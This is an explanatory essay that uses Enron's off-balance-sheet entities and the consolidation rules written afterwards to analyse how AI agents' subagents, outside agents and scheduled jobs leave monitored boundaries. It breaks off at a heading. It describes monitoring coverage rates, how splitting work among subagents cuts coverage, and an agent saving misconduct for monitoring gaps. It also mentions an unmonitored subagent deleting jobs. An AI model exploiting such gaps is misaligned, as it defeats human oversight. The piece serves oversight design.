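# Keeping AI Agents' Subagents and Tools Under Oversight: Lessons from Off-Balance-Sheet Accounting

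## What is the monitored boundary of an AI agent, and how can work leave it?

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with limited human direction. The model itself only produces text, so it acts through tool calls. It writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request to read a file, run a command or send an email. The surrounding software executes the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to work out the next step. A run may contain three such steps or several hundred. The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts is its principal.

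Agents also hand work to other agents. An agent that divides a task and assigns the parts is an orchestrator, and an agent that another agent starts or instructs to do one of the parts is a subagent. The manual for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, describes a typical arrangement. The main agent writes a message setting out the job. The subagent usually starts from that message without seeing the conversation so far, does the work with its own set of tools, and returns a summary. By default it can start subagents of its own, down to three layers below the main conversation, and up to twenty can run at once. The main reason to delegate is that a model can hold only so much text in view, and pages of test output would crowd out the conversation. The feature is meant to keep detail out of the main record for this practical reason, not to conceal it.

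Suppose a company buys parts from a few hundred suppliers and uses an agent to reconcile their invoices by checking each one against the purchase order and delivery note before payment. One day the agent finds 400 invoices waiting and starts a subagent to work through the ones that don't match. Forty of the delivery notes are bad scans, so the agent sends them to another firm's agent that specialises in reading such documents. It then schedules a nightly job to match invoices that arrive after hours. The finance manager receives a short reply saying that 394 invoices were reconciled and six queried. How much of this work could the company reconstruct?

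### What a monitor reads

An agent's run normally leaves a transcript of the instructions, any written reasoning from the model, each tool call and each result. A monitor checks these transcripts for signs of trouble. The monitor can be a person, but there is far too much text for people to read, so it is usually a second language model.

In April 2026, Anthropic described how it monitors its internal use of agents. One monitor reads only what the agent wrote, and another also reads the prompt, the text the agent was given. A further stage filters out false alarms and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 runs a week by hand. All of this happens after the agent has acted, so it can lead to a repair but cannot stop the action. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for testing environments that blocks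 a suspicious tool call before it runs.

A monitor's coverage is the share of agent activity it examines, which can vary greatly within one company. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the rates Anthropic gave in August. For most internal users, the output-only monitor examined every response with extended reasoning from the most common agent software, and 5% of such responses elsewhere that showed signs of tool use. Another monitor, which also covered prompts, examined 25% of the steps in which a common coding agent might do something with real effects. For other internal traffic with signs of tool use, the rate was 0.2%, and there was a further, inconsistent sample of 0.02% of everything. By the end of that month, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents running its frontier models.

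Sampling 25% of steps can show a monitor more than a quarter of a run, because each prompt includes the run's earlier steps. One sampled step late in a long run therefore shows much of what came before. If the draws are independent, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one step in a run with ten eligible steps. If two of those steps are given to a subagent, its record starts afresh and the parent's transcript doesn't include them, so the monitor has a 44% chance of reading at least one of the two. Splitting a job among many short-lived subagents can therefore reduce coverage of the parts without changing the official sampling rate.

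The monitored boundary separates activity that an overseer records and can review from activity that it does not. It differs from coverage, which is how much of the recorded activity someone actually reads, because much of the activity inside the boundary can go unread. For instance, Anthropic excluded some non-coding use from monitoring altogether but logged most of that use. If something goes wrong in the logged use, an investigator can still review the logs, but there are no records to review for activity outside the boundary.

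### Permission, record and responsibility

Whether an agent is allowed to do something, whether anyone keeps a record of it, and whether anyone is accountable for it are separate questions, and a system can settle one without settling the others. For example, the invoice subagent may be allowed to read suppliers' bank details but leave no lasting record of having read them, or the logs may fully record a payment that nobody approved.

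An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly gives a case of a good record with no permission behind it. An assistant has one agent summarise a financial report and another email the highlights. The logs contain the call from one service to the next. They contain no decision by anyone to let the email agent read the report; the access simply travelled along with the request. The article contrasts this with a cleaner arrangement, in which a payer's agent instructs a bookkeeping agent, which instructs a banking agent. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money. The bookkeeping agent needs to know that the request came from an authorised payer, and nothing more. (The article's author is developing a protocol to fix this problem, and so has some interest in its looking large, but the examples don't depend on that.)

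A person or an organisation must ultimately be responsible for what an agent does. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that an agent has no legal personhood, so any standing it has comes from a principal. The delegation chain is the sequence of handovers from the principal to the agent that finally acts, and it often cannot be reconstructed from the logs. According to figures the paper cites, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to access one another. If three agents share a key, their log entries are indistinguishable. A supplier whose bank details leak will still complain to the company, whatever the company's permissions and logs contain.

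### Three routes out

Of the three, the subagent is the closest to the main agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's main transcript shows a delegation as a single row with the subagent's name and a few words about the task. Everything the subagent reads, runs and edits goes into a separate file, which the software deletes after 30 days by default. When subagents start their own subagents in an ordinary terminal session, only the top subagent's summary comes back to the user.

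The company can still control and monitor the subagent. Session-wide rules that forbid certain commands also apply inside it. So do hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically at set moments, such as just before a tool call. A company could use a hook to copy every action to a central log, which would keep the invoice subagent within the boundary. Without that log, a company that archives only main transcripts has just one row and a summary. An auditor who later asks why the agent accepted a mismatched invoice will find the decision but no record of how it was reached.

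Documents sent to another firm go further outside the monitored boundary. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a common language for agents from different makers. It allows for agents that may be opaque to each other, meaning they exchange work without access to one another's internal state, memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to delegate tasks without a human arranging the handover. The opacity makes commercial sense, since few firms would let a customer's software inspect their own.

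The company can log forty delivery notes going out and forty readings coming back, but it cannot see whether the other firm's agent kept copies or passed the scans to a subcontractor. A hook would not help, because any such record belongs to someone else, and the company would need a contract or the firm's goodwill to get it. In an example from O'Reilly, an agent with permission to read revenue figures delegates to a charting agent, which calls an outside service to draw the chart. The figures leave the company even though each step looked acceptable.

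Work can also leave the monitored boundary by continuing after the session that started it has ended. In Claude Code, a repeating task tied to a session stops when the session closes and expires after seven days in any case, which limits how long a forgotten task can run. But if the user moves the session to the background, the task keeps running with no window open. A subagent can also leave a command running after its own turn ends. Other scheduled tasks don't depend on a session at all. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of a job that runs on Anthropic's servers at two every morning, where it fetches the top software bug, attempts a fix and drafts the change for review. Anthropic says there are no approval prompts during such a run.

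The company can see in Tuesday's transcript that the nightly invoice job was created, and the job is listed under the account that created it. But the job runs on someone else's machines, so a monitor that collects transcripts from the office computers will miss the runs, and nobody is there at two in the morning to deny an action. If the company changes its payment rules on Thursday, the job may well keep matching invoices under the old rules.

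### Accident, configuration and choice

Any of these routes can open for different reasons, and sometimes it happens by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration at an outside testing firm had given its models internet access. Anthropic has since begun building controls to stop its own staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The invoice company would have a similar accident if the nightly job ran under an account that its logging software wasn't set up to track.

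Often, though, an operator sets the boundary on purpose, for example by choosing a 0.2% sampling rate or deleting transcripts after 30 days. There may be good reasons for this. Reading everything costs money, and a complete log of invoice work contains every supplier's bank details.

The agent's own choice is harder to define, because delegation is nearly always the agent's choice in a trivial sense. In Claude Code, the model picks a subagent by matching the task to the descriptions it has been given. The narrower, worrying case is an agent that takes a route *because* no monitor covers it. Anthropic monitors for this, and the list of things its monitors flag, which thezvi reproduces, includes attempts by an agent to make itself or other agents harder to observe.

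The harm from a monitoring gap depends on whether the agent can find and use it. If a monitor covers 80% of activity and misconduct is spread evenly, it misses about a fifth of the cases it would otherwise have caught, which is tolerable. But if the agent can tell where the gap is and saves its misconduct for it, a monitor covering 99% of activity may catch nothing. In April Anthropic conceded that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there were simple ways to switch the monitoring off. It argued that its situation was still closer to the first case, because its models did not name these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones, and were unlikely to exploit them competently without being told the details. The models' answers are only indirect evidence of how they would act.

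thezvi objects that a monitoring system should never contain a completely safe zone, and proposes giving every output some random chance of inspection, however harmless it looks. This seems right, and it costs little. It is also weak protection against rare acts. At a rate of 0.02%, an agent would have to do something about 3,500 times before the odds of a monitor reading even one instance reached evens.

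It can be impossible to tell the causes apart afterwards, because the evidence would have been in the missing monitoring record. In one case from rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an unmonitored subagent deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to check this against.

### The boundary of a balance sheet

Accountants have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given day, but companies do much of their business through other legal entities, so accountants have to decide which of these to include. Some are special purpose entities, created for a narrow purpose such as holding assets and the debt that finances them. An entity's debts appear on the company's balance sheet if the company consolidates it, which means including the entity's assets,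 debts and results in the company's own financial statements. A debt left off the balance sheet still exists, and if the company has guaranteed it, the company can still bear the loss, as happened at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Accounting rules therefore need a test for which entities to include, and the invoice company needs one for its subagent, the other firm's agent and the nightly job. The AI case is harder in one respect. A company that puts debt into a separate entity generally knows it has done so, even when its investors don't, whereas the invoice company may not know that the nightly job exists.

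## How did Enron keep debts and losses off its balance sheet?

Until 2003, American accountants presumed that a company should consolidate an SPE it had set up or filled with its own assets. The company, known as the sponsor, did not have to consolidate the SPE if an owner independent of the sponsor controlled it and supplied equity worth at least 3% of its assets. That equity had to stay at risk for the whole life of the deal. Equity is the owners' own money, and it absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. So if an SPE held $100 million of assets and its independent owner supplied $3 million of equity, the other $97 million could be debt that the sponsor left off its balance sheet.

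Enron badly wanted to keep debt off its balance sheet. In the late 1990s it already had a lot of debt and was putting large sums into projects that would earn little for years. More borrowing would have threatened its credit rating, which its energy-trading business depended on, and issuing new shares would have cut earnings per share. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Reissues Financial Reports*, Enron's off-balance-sheet partnerships lowered the debt it reported, protected its rating and helped it borrow cheaply.

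*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), prepared for Enron's board two months after the company went bankrupt, reconstructs the main deals. Lawyers for Powers, Troubh and Winokur reviewed more than 430,000 pages and interviewed over 65 people. But they couldn't compel anyone to talk, and several of the people who knew most, including Enron's finance chief and its auditors at Arthur Andersen, told them little or nothing.

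The 3% was only a minimum. Powers and colleagues explain that it came from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, who held that the right amount depended on the deal. Money didn't count as at risk if somebody had guaranteed it. Whether the independent owner really had control was a matter of judgement, with no numerical threshold.

### Chewco

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, set up an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares, CalPERS contributed $250 million in cash, and the two controlled it jointly. Enron therefore left JEDI's debts off its balance sheet. It had good grounds to do so, because CalPERS was independent of Enron and had provided half the capital.

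In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger fund and agreed to buy out CalPERS's stake in JEDI for $383 million. If Enron had taken over the stake itself, it would have had to consolidate JEDI, so it needed a new partner quickly.

Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, offered to run the new partner, Chewco, himself. Lawyers told him that Enron would then have to disclose his role to shareholders, and that he would need the chairman's approval. So the job went to Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow and was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply. Kopper also needed the chairman's approval, but Powers and colleagues found no evidence that he got it. The lawyers drew up Chewco's papers in about 48 hours.

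At first Chewco had no equity. Two banks lent the whole $383 million, and Enron guaranteed the loans. The plan was to replace these loans before the year ended with financing that passed the 3% test. In December Chewco took a $240 million loan from Barclays, again with Enron's guarantee, and a $132 million advance from JEDI itself. That left $11.5 million for equity, almost exactly 3% of the total.

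Kopper supplied about $125,000 of the equity, and nobody could find an outsider willing to supply the rest. Instead, Barclays lent $11.4 million to two shell companies that stood behind Chewco. The papers were labelled "certificates" and the interest "yield", so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. This was apparently not unusual at the time.

Chewco might have passed the test if Barclays had been willing to take the risk, but the bank insisted on security. On the closing day, $6.6 million in cash from JEDI, which had just sold one of its assets, went into reserve accounts pledged to repay Barclays. A lender holding cash collateral isn't at risk for that amount, so at most $4.9 million of the equity was at risk, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital, and Chewco failed the test. Keeping JEDI off Enron's balance sheet depended on its having an independent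 partner, so both entities should have been on the balance sheet from November 1997, but they stayed off it until 2001.

Enron was keen to pass the test, and Powers and colleagues couldn't decide whether it set up an entity that failed because of carelessness or because people at Enron put their own interests first. Later events give some support to the second explanation. When Enron bought Chewco out in March 2001, Kopper and a friend to whom he had passed part of his interest ended up with about $10.5 million on their $125,000 investment. Enron's treasurer said he had proposed a return of $1 million.

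### The finance chief on both sides

In June 1999 the board allowed Fastow to run a partnership, later known as LJM1, that would do business with Enron, this time openly. It had $1 million from Fastow and $15 million from two investors linked to banks. Its main purpose was to hedge a single investment.

Enron had paid $10 million for shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider, and by May 1999 they were worth about $300 million. It had agreed not to sell them before the end of the year, but it had to report every change in their price as income or loss. Companies usually protect themselves with a hedge, in which an outsider agrees to bear the loss for a fee, but Enron's stake was so large and hard to sell that a commercial hedge would have been impossible or prohibitively expensive.

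So Enron transferred 3.4 million of its own shares to LJM1 in exchange for a promise to pay $64 million. LJM1 passed 1.6 million of the shares, plus $3.75 million in cash, to a subsidiary called Swap Sub. In return, Swap Sub gave Enron the right to sell it the Rhythms shares at $56 each. If the market price fell below $56, Swap Sub would owe Enron money and would have to pay most of it with Enron's own shares.

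Swap Sub opened with assets of about $84 million, discounted because it couldn't freely sell the shares it held, and an obligation to Enron valued at $104 million. Its equity was about minus $20 million, when the rule required at least 3%. Early in 2000, Enron's head of research, Vincent Kaminski, estimated a 68% chance that Swap Sub would be unable to pay.

Enron ended the arrangement that spring on terms that Powers and colleagues found hard to explain. Fastow's family foundation had put $25,000 into a partnership with a financial stake in the outcome, and about two months later it received $4.5 million. Two other Enron employees each turned $5,800 into roughly $1 million. One of them, Ben Glisan, was then representing Enron in its next and largest set of deals with Fastow.

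Around 50 investors committed $394 million to LJM2, a second Fastow partnership. Part of its business was buying assets that Enron wanted off its books. Late in 1999, close to the end of reporting periods, Enron sold seven assets to the two partnerships. It later bought back five of them, some within months. The partnerships made a profit on every one, even where the asset seemed to have lost value. There is some evidence that in three cases Enron had promised in advance to protect the buyer against loss, which would mean that these were not real sales. There are also more innocent explanations.

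### Hedges made of Enron stock

In 2000, Enron repeated the Rhythms idea on a much larger scale with four SPEs called the Raptors.

LJM2 put $30 million in cash into the Raptor as the outside equity. Enron put in a $50 million note, along with its own shares and rights to receive more. The shares and rights were worth $537 million at market prices, but the two sides valued them about 35%, or $187 million, lower because the Raptor agreed not to sell or hedge the shares for three years. In return, the Raptor gave Enron a $400 million note. Enron added the $187 million discount to LJM2's $30 million and counted the total, $217 million, as the losses the Raptor could absorb.

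LJM2 had to recover its investment before the Raptor could begin hedging. This condition was not in the Raptor's contracts or in what the board saw. Enron paid the Raptor $41 million for the right to sell it Enron shares at $57.50, when they were trading at $68. On its face, Enron was betting against its own stock. In August the Raptor paid $41 million to LJM2. The accountants classed the payment as a profit on the investment, so on paper LJM2's original $30 million was still at risk, but Fastow told LJM2's investors that they had already received their capital back plus a return.

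The Raptor started hedging only after that. It promised to pay Enron for any losses on a list of investments with a nominal value of $734 million, in exchange for any gains. If an investment lost $10 million in a quarter, Enron recorded a $10 million loss on the investment and a $10 million gain on the contract, so its reported income didn't change.

The gain was worth something only if the Raptor could pay, and almost all it had to pay with was Enron stock. If the investments lost $150 million while Enron's share price stood still, the Raptor could cover the loss from its $217 million, although Enron would only be getting back value it had put in. If Enron's shares also fell by 40%, that alone would cost the Raptor about $215 million and use up nearly all its capacity before it had covered any loss on the investments. The investments and Enron's shares were quite likely to fall together,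 because many of the investments were in technology and energy companies, and a market downturn that hurt those companies would also hurt Enron.

Raptor III was even more fragile. It was meant to hedge Enron's stake in the New Power Company, an electricity retailer that Enron had created, but it held New Power stock itself. When the stock price fell, Raptor III owed more and had less to pay with. New Power went public in October 2000 at $21 a share and had fallen below $10 by mid-November.

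Once LJM2 had its money, nobody on the other side of the deals had much reason to argue with Enron. The first Raptor's hedges were all dated 3 August 2000, though the parties agreed many, and perhaps all, of them in mid-September. One of the hedged stocks, Avici Systems, reached its all-time high of $162.50 on 3 August and was trading at about $95 by mid-September. The earlier date let Enron offset almost $75 million of losses that had already happened. Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why that date was chosen, but a counterparty with its own money at stake would hardly have accepted it.

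As the Raptors ran short, Enron supported them. In October 2000 it agreed to compensate the first Raptor if Enron's shares fell below $81, so it was in effect insuring the vehicle that was supposed to insure it. In December it pooled the four vehicles' resources for 45 days, long enough to get past the year-end. By late March 2001 the shortfall was $504 million, and Enron committed up to 30 million more shares, which allowed it to report a loss of $36.6 million instead of $504 million. By September the share price had fallen to $27, and Enron closed the Raptors and took a pre-tax charge of $710 million.

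The Raptors had greatly inflated Enron's reported profits. Excluding that final charge, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $1.5 billion over the five quarters to September 2001. Without the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million. In the last quarter of 2000, it would have reported a loss of $176 million instead of a profit of $286 million.

### The restatement of November 2001

On 8 November 2001 Enron announced that it would restate its accounts back to 1997. In a press release that day, Enron (2001) told investors not to rely any longer on the old statements or on the audit reports for 1997 to 2000. Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001), a filing with the SEC, set out the following changes.

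| Year | Net income as reported ($m) | Net income restated ($m) | Year-end debt as reported ($m) | Year-end debt restated ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 9 | 6,254 | 6,965 |
| 1998 | 703 | 590 | 7,357 | 7,918 |
| 1999 | 893 | 643 | 8,152 | 8,837 |
| 2000 | 979 | 847 | 10,229 | 10,857 |

All of the extra debt came from Chewco and JEDI. It was $711 million at the end of 1997, $561 million at the end of 1998, $685 million at the end of 1999 and $628 million at the end of 2000. These balances shouldn't be added together, because much of the same debt is counted in more than one year. Enron also cut its income for the four years by $591 million, of which Chewco and JEDI accounted for $396 million and Swap Sub for $103 million. The remaining $92 million came from old audit corrections that had been considered too small to make at the time. Powers and colleagues give slightly different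 figures for Chewco and JEDI in 1997 and 1998. For 2001, Enron raised income by $17 million in the first quarter and $5 million in the second, and cut it by $17 million in the third. Debt for the first two quarters didn't change, because Enron had already consolidated JEDI by then.

The restatement left the Raptors' hedging gains in Enron's accounts. It corrected a separate mistake, which was that Enron had given the Raptors shares in exchange for IOUs and counted the IOUs as if shareholders had paid in cash. This had inflated shareholders' equity by $172 million in 2000 and by $1 billion in early 2001. Even after the $710 million charge, Enron's accounts still showed a net pre-tax gain of $367 million from the Raptors, which had essentially been paying Enron in its own stock.

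### The board, the auditor and the footnotes

The directors knew that Fastow had a conflict of interest, and they approved it twice. They relied on controls that required the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer to approve every deal and a board committee to review the deals each year. The annual reviews reportedly took ten to fifteen minutes. Management's list for 1999 included only eight of the ten deals, and its list for 2000 omitted the buybacks. In at least 13 deals, the people negotiating for Enron reported directly or indirectly to Fastow. The approval form came with the boxes already ticked. Nobody obtained a figure for what Fastow was earning until October 2001, after newspapers had started writing about it. The figure was more than $30 million.

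The directors seem to have known about some of these arrangements but not others. Notes from the committee meeting on the first Raptor, apparently taken by the corporate secretary, say "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility". In other words, the hedge left the economic risk with Enron. The first risk on the list shown to the committee was "accounting scrutiny". The board approved the deal the next day. However, Powers and colleagues found no sign that management ever brought Raptor III or the March 2001 rescue to the board, or any record that the board had heard of Kopper's part in Chewco.

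*The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, judged the board more harshly. The subcommittee had subpoenas, over a million pages of documents and interviews with 13 directors, and it concluded that the board "knowingly allowed" high-risk accounting and billions of dollars of activity off the books. The earlier investigators also thought the board had failed, but they put more weight on what management had kept from it. One of them, Winokur, had chaired the finance committee that recommended the Raptors, and he took no part in the chapters judging the board. The two verdicts are compatible if they apply to different deals, because the directors had been told enough about the first Raptor to stop it but can't have knowingly allowed a vehicle they hadn't been told about.

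Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, charged $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and LJM deals, on top of its normal audit fees, so it was auditing structures it had helped to design. The subcommittee wanted to bar auditors from doing this, and Congress restricted it later that month in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that the firm had been wrong about Swap Sub and hadn't known about Chewco's cash collateral. On 5 February 2001, some of Andersen's partners met to discuss serious concerns about the LJM deals. A week later, two of them attended a meeting of Enron's audit committee, and one reported that the firm had found no material weaknesses.

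Enron did give investors long disclosures, but they left out important facts. From mid-2000 the footnotes to its accounts referred to the LJM partnerships only as "the Related Party", run by an unnamed "senior officer". Enron disclosed that $123 million had been spent on options on its stock, but not that these were options to sell, which would pay off only if the stock fell. It also assured readers that the terms were reasonable compared with what outsiders would have agreed, but the investigators could find nobody who had checked. After months of work with access to Enron's files, Powers and colleagues still couldn't tell which deals some of the footnotes described. Outsiders, who lacked that access, couldn't work it out either. "We can't make any valuation of Enron," an analyst said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron, Dynegy confirm talks; Enron restates earnings*, the week the restatement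 came out.

### What broke the rule and what didn't

Only some of this was Enron breaking a sound rule. It did so with Chewco and Swap Sub, which both plainly lacked the required equity, as Enron and Andersen agreed once they looked properly. Because Chewco didn't qualify to stay off the balance sheet, JEDI didn't either.

It is less clear whether the Raptors' accounting broke the rules. On paper, each had its $30 million from an outside partnership, LJM2, and Andersen had been involved at every step. Powers and colleagues thought the accounting was probably wrong because LJM2 had already got its money back, but that depends on whether a payment to LJM2 returned its investment or was a profit on it. They reached no firm conclusion on whether Fastow controlled the LJM partnerships. He ran both, but some investment decisions needed the other investors' approval, and LJM2's investors could remove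 him with a 75% vote, later reduced to two-thirds.

Between 1993 and 1997, JEDI met the rule with plenty to spare, and its debts still stayed off Enron's balance sheet. Much larger debts also stayed off. In November 2001, Enron warned that it might have to repay or refinance the debts of two more unconsolidated entities, Osprey Trust ($2.4 billion) and Marlin Water Trust ($915 million), or sell their assets, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron faces Nov. 26 deadline on partnership collateral*. The restatement covered neither entity, though together they owed more than four times the most it added to Enron's debt at any year-end.

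Suppose Enron had found a truly independent investor to run Chewco and put in $11.5 million with no collateral. The accounting rules would then have allowed Enron to keep about $700 million of debt off its balance sheet, even though it would still have been guaranteeing the $240 million loan.

### Why the boundary was weak

When a threshold is fixed, people know exactly how much they must do to meet it. At Chewco, a $6.6 million shortfall in equity determined whether $711 million of debt belonged on Enron's balance sheet, which gave people a strong incentive to work on the equity and ignore the debt. A 1997 note, apparently in Glisan's handwriting, lists "minimization of 3rd party capital" among Chewco's unique characteristics. Glisan wouldn't explain what he meant. Enron could also choose when the test applied. Andersen wanted the 3% recalculated whenever a Raptor signed a new hedge, but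 because the hedges shared an August date, Enron had to calculate it only once. An AI agent that can see a gap in monitoring could exploit it in a similar way.

The independent owner was supposed to guard against this. An outsider with money at risk will ask awkward questions and refuse bad terms, so the sponsor's accountants can rely on the outsider's self-interest. But Kopper was an employee with $125,000 in the deal, and Fastow was negotiating with people whose bonuses he could influence. LJM2's other investors were real outsiders, but they got their money back within months and had little reason to care what happened to the Raptors after that.

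Enron had transferred little of the risk. It had guaranteed Chewco's loan, and the Raptors could pay Enron only in Enron's own shares, whose value Enron then guaranteed as well. Under the 3% rule, accountants checked who had supplied a small amount of equity and focused much less on who would bear any losses. The replacement rules made that second question central.

Nobody whose job was to object could see all of these arrangements. The chief accounting officer thought his job was mainly to confirm that the right people had signed, and the chief risk officer thought his was to assess Enron's risk. Andersen knew about the $11.4 million from Barclays but, by its own account, not about the cash behind it. The board knew about Fastow but not about Kopper. Yet Enron's accountants tracked the Raptors' shortfall in a report that they updated daily and circulated to the finance, risk and accounting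 departments. In February 2001, when two Raptors already owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay, the board's committees met to review the year's deals, and apparently nobody showed them the report.

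## How do the rules written after Enron decide who must consolidate an entity?

In January 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules, replaced the 3% rule with an interpretation called FIN 46. It issued a revised version, FIN 46(R), that December, rewrote the central test in 2009 and adjusted it in 2015. A company now first determines whether it has a variable interest in an entity, roughly a financial stake in how well the entity does. If so, it determines whether the entity is a variable interest entity (VIE), one in which share ownership is a poor guide to control. If it is, the company determines whether it is the VIE's primary beneficiary, the party that must consolidate. Later events can require the company to reassess these conclusions.

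FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009), which contains the rewritten test, also known as FAS 167, explains the reasoning behind this procedure. Shareholders in an ordinary company bear the first losses, so they resist arrangements that let other people take risks at their expense. Whoever holds most of the votes therefore usually has control. But if the owners have invested too little to keep the business going, the people supplying the rest of the money are unlikely to leave the important decisions to them. Control then comes from guarantees, loans and management contracts, and the party with the most votes may not have it.

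### A stake in the outcome

A variable interest is a stake, loan, guarantee or contract whose value rises and falls with the entity's net assets. An item counts if it absorbs the entity's risk rather than adding to it, whatever the paperwork calls it. Suppose an entity owns a building and has agreed to sell it next year at a fixed price. The buyer will gain or lose if the building's value changes, so the buyer has a variable interest. If the entity has instead agreed to buy a building at a fixed price, the contract adds to the entity's risk, so the seller normally has no variable interest.

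Enron's Raptors show why the direction in which risk moves matters. The hedges transferred Enron's investment losses to the Raptors, so they alone probably wouldn't have given Enron a variable interest. But Enron later agreed to protect the first Raptor against a fall in Enron's share price, and so took back the risk of the Enron shares that Raptor held.

A variable interest can also be implicit. A company that may have to protect another investor from an entity's losses can have a variable interest even without a contract with the entity. A company with no variable interest, direct or indirect, can't be the primary beneficiary, and the disclosure rules for VIEs don't apply to it.

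### Thin equity and hollow ownership

An entity is a VIE if its design meets any one of three conditions. The first is that its equity at risk is too small to finance its activities without further support from someone who agrees to bear losses. The second is that its equity investors, as a group, lack any of the following: the power to direct its most important activities, the obligation to absorb its losses, or the right to its profits. The third is that some investors have votes out of proportion to their financial stakes, and the entity acts almost entirely for an investor with disproportionately few votes. FASB added the third condition to stop companies from using votes that have no practical effect to hide who controls an entity.

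The rules are also much stricter about whose money counts as equity. They exclude money that the entity, or anyone else involved with it, lent or gave to the investor. None of the money that Barclays lent to Chewco's shell companies would count today, whether or not cash backed it, because Barclays was also Chewco's main lender. That leaves only Kopper's own contribution, about 0.03% of Chewco's capital. Accountants must also disregard any term that has no real effect on who must consolidate the entity.

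Some entities are exempt from the procedure, including most not-for-profit organisations and many ordinary businesses. But a company must still test an ordinary business if the company helped design it, if the business acts almost entirely for the company, if the company supplies more than half of its loss-bearing finance, or if the business mainly packages assets for investors. These conditions cover most of the reasons a sponsor would want an SPE.

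A company may also leave an entity out if the entity dates from before 31 December 2003 and the company can't get the facts it needs after "an exhaustive effort". It must then disclose how many such entities there are and how much it could lose. FASB expected this to be rare, especially where the company had helped design the entity. The exemption doesn't cover newer entities, so a company has good reason to secure access to the information before it signs anything.

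If an entity isn't a VIE, the older voting rule applies, and a company with more than half of the votes normally consolidates.

### Measuring expected losses

Whether an entity's equity is too thin depends on its expected losses, which measure how far outcomes fall below the average, weighted by probability. Even an entity that is sure to make a profit can therefore have expected losses. In an example from Deloitte's *Expected Losses and Expected Residual Returns*, an entity's average cash flow is $800,000, so a scenario in which it receives $760,000 counts as a shortfall of $40,000.

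Suppose a sponsor sets up an entity with assets of 100. An outside investor supplies equity of 3, a second outsider buys a note for 11, and banks lend the other 86. The noteholder gets paid only after the banks, and the sponsor guarantees the bank loans. The sponsor also chooses the assets and arranges the borrowing. If we ignore interest and discounting, the assets end up worth 110 with probability 0.4, 100 with probability 0.4, and 80 with probability 0.2.

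The average is (0.4 × 110) + (0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × 80) = 100. Only the last outcome falls below it, by 20, so expected losses are 0.2 × 20 = 4. The gains above the average, which accountants call expected residual returns, are 0.4 × 10 = 4. Equity of 3 would have satisfied the 3% rule, but it is less than the expected losses of 4, so the entity is a VIE.

Equity of 4 might have been enough, but if the assets fell to 80, other people would still have to bear 16 of the loss. The comparison shows only whether the owners' equity can cover ordinary losses, not the losses of a bad year.

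A real calculation needs many more scenarios, sometimes thousands, and discounts their cash flows at the risk-free interest rate. It leaves out payments to and from the holders of variable interests, which is why the sponsor's guarantee doesn't raise the 80 to 86 here. The result also depends on the probabilities someone chooses. If the chance of ending at 80 were 0.1, with 0.2 for 110 and 0.7 for 100, the average would still be 100, but expected losses would be only 2 and equity of 3 would cover them. According to Deloitte, companies can now usually judge whether equity is sufficient without a calculation, and do one only when that judgement is inconclusive.

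### The 2003 test

Under FIN 46 and FIN 46(R), the calculation also determined which party was the primary beneficiary and had to consolidate the entity. This was the party that would absorb a majority of the expected losses, receive a majority of the expected residual returns, or both. If one party would absorb most of the expected losses and another would receive most of the expected residual returns, the one absorbing the losses consolidated.

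When the assets end at 80, the equity investor loses its 3, the noteholder loses its 11, and the sponsor pays the banks the remaining 6. The noteholder therefore bears 11 of the 20 lost, or 55%. The equity investor collects all the gains, but the rules put losses ahead of gains, so the noteholder must consolidate. It reports the entity's assets of 100 even though it put in 11 and makes none of the decisions, and the sponsor that runs the entity reports none of them.

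This result depends heavily on how management describes the bad outcome. Suppose it expects a rarer but deeper fall, with the assets ending at 110, 100 or 60 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is still 100 and expected losses are still 0.1 × 40 = 4, but the sponsor's guarantee now costs 26 in the bad outcome, which changes the result.

| Party | Loss if assets end at 80 | Share of expected losses | Loss if assets end at 60 | Share of expected losses |
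|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity investor | 3 | 15% | 3 | 7.5% |
| Noteholder | 11 | 55% | 11 | 27.5% |
| Sponsor | 6 | 30% | 26 | 65% |

Nobody can observe whether the risk is a one-in-five chance of losing 20 or a one-in-ten chance of losing 40. A sponsor could keep the entity off its balance sheet by choosing the first description.

The 2003 test still improved on the 3% rule, because it counted guarantees and depended partly on who would bear the losses. Without the note, the sponsor would have borne 17 of the 20 lost and had to consolidate. But a sponsor could still arrange the entity to stay under the threshold. If the note were 7 and the banks lent 90, the sponsor would bear exactly half of the loss, which isn't a majority. The equity investor would then have to consolidate because it receives all the gains. If two unrelated investors split the equity equally, neither would receive a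 majority of the gains, so nobody would have to consolidate.

### The exemption for qualifying SPEs

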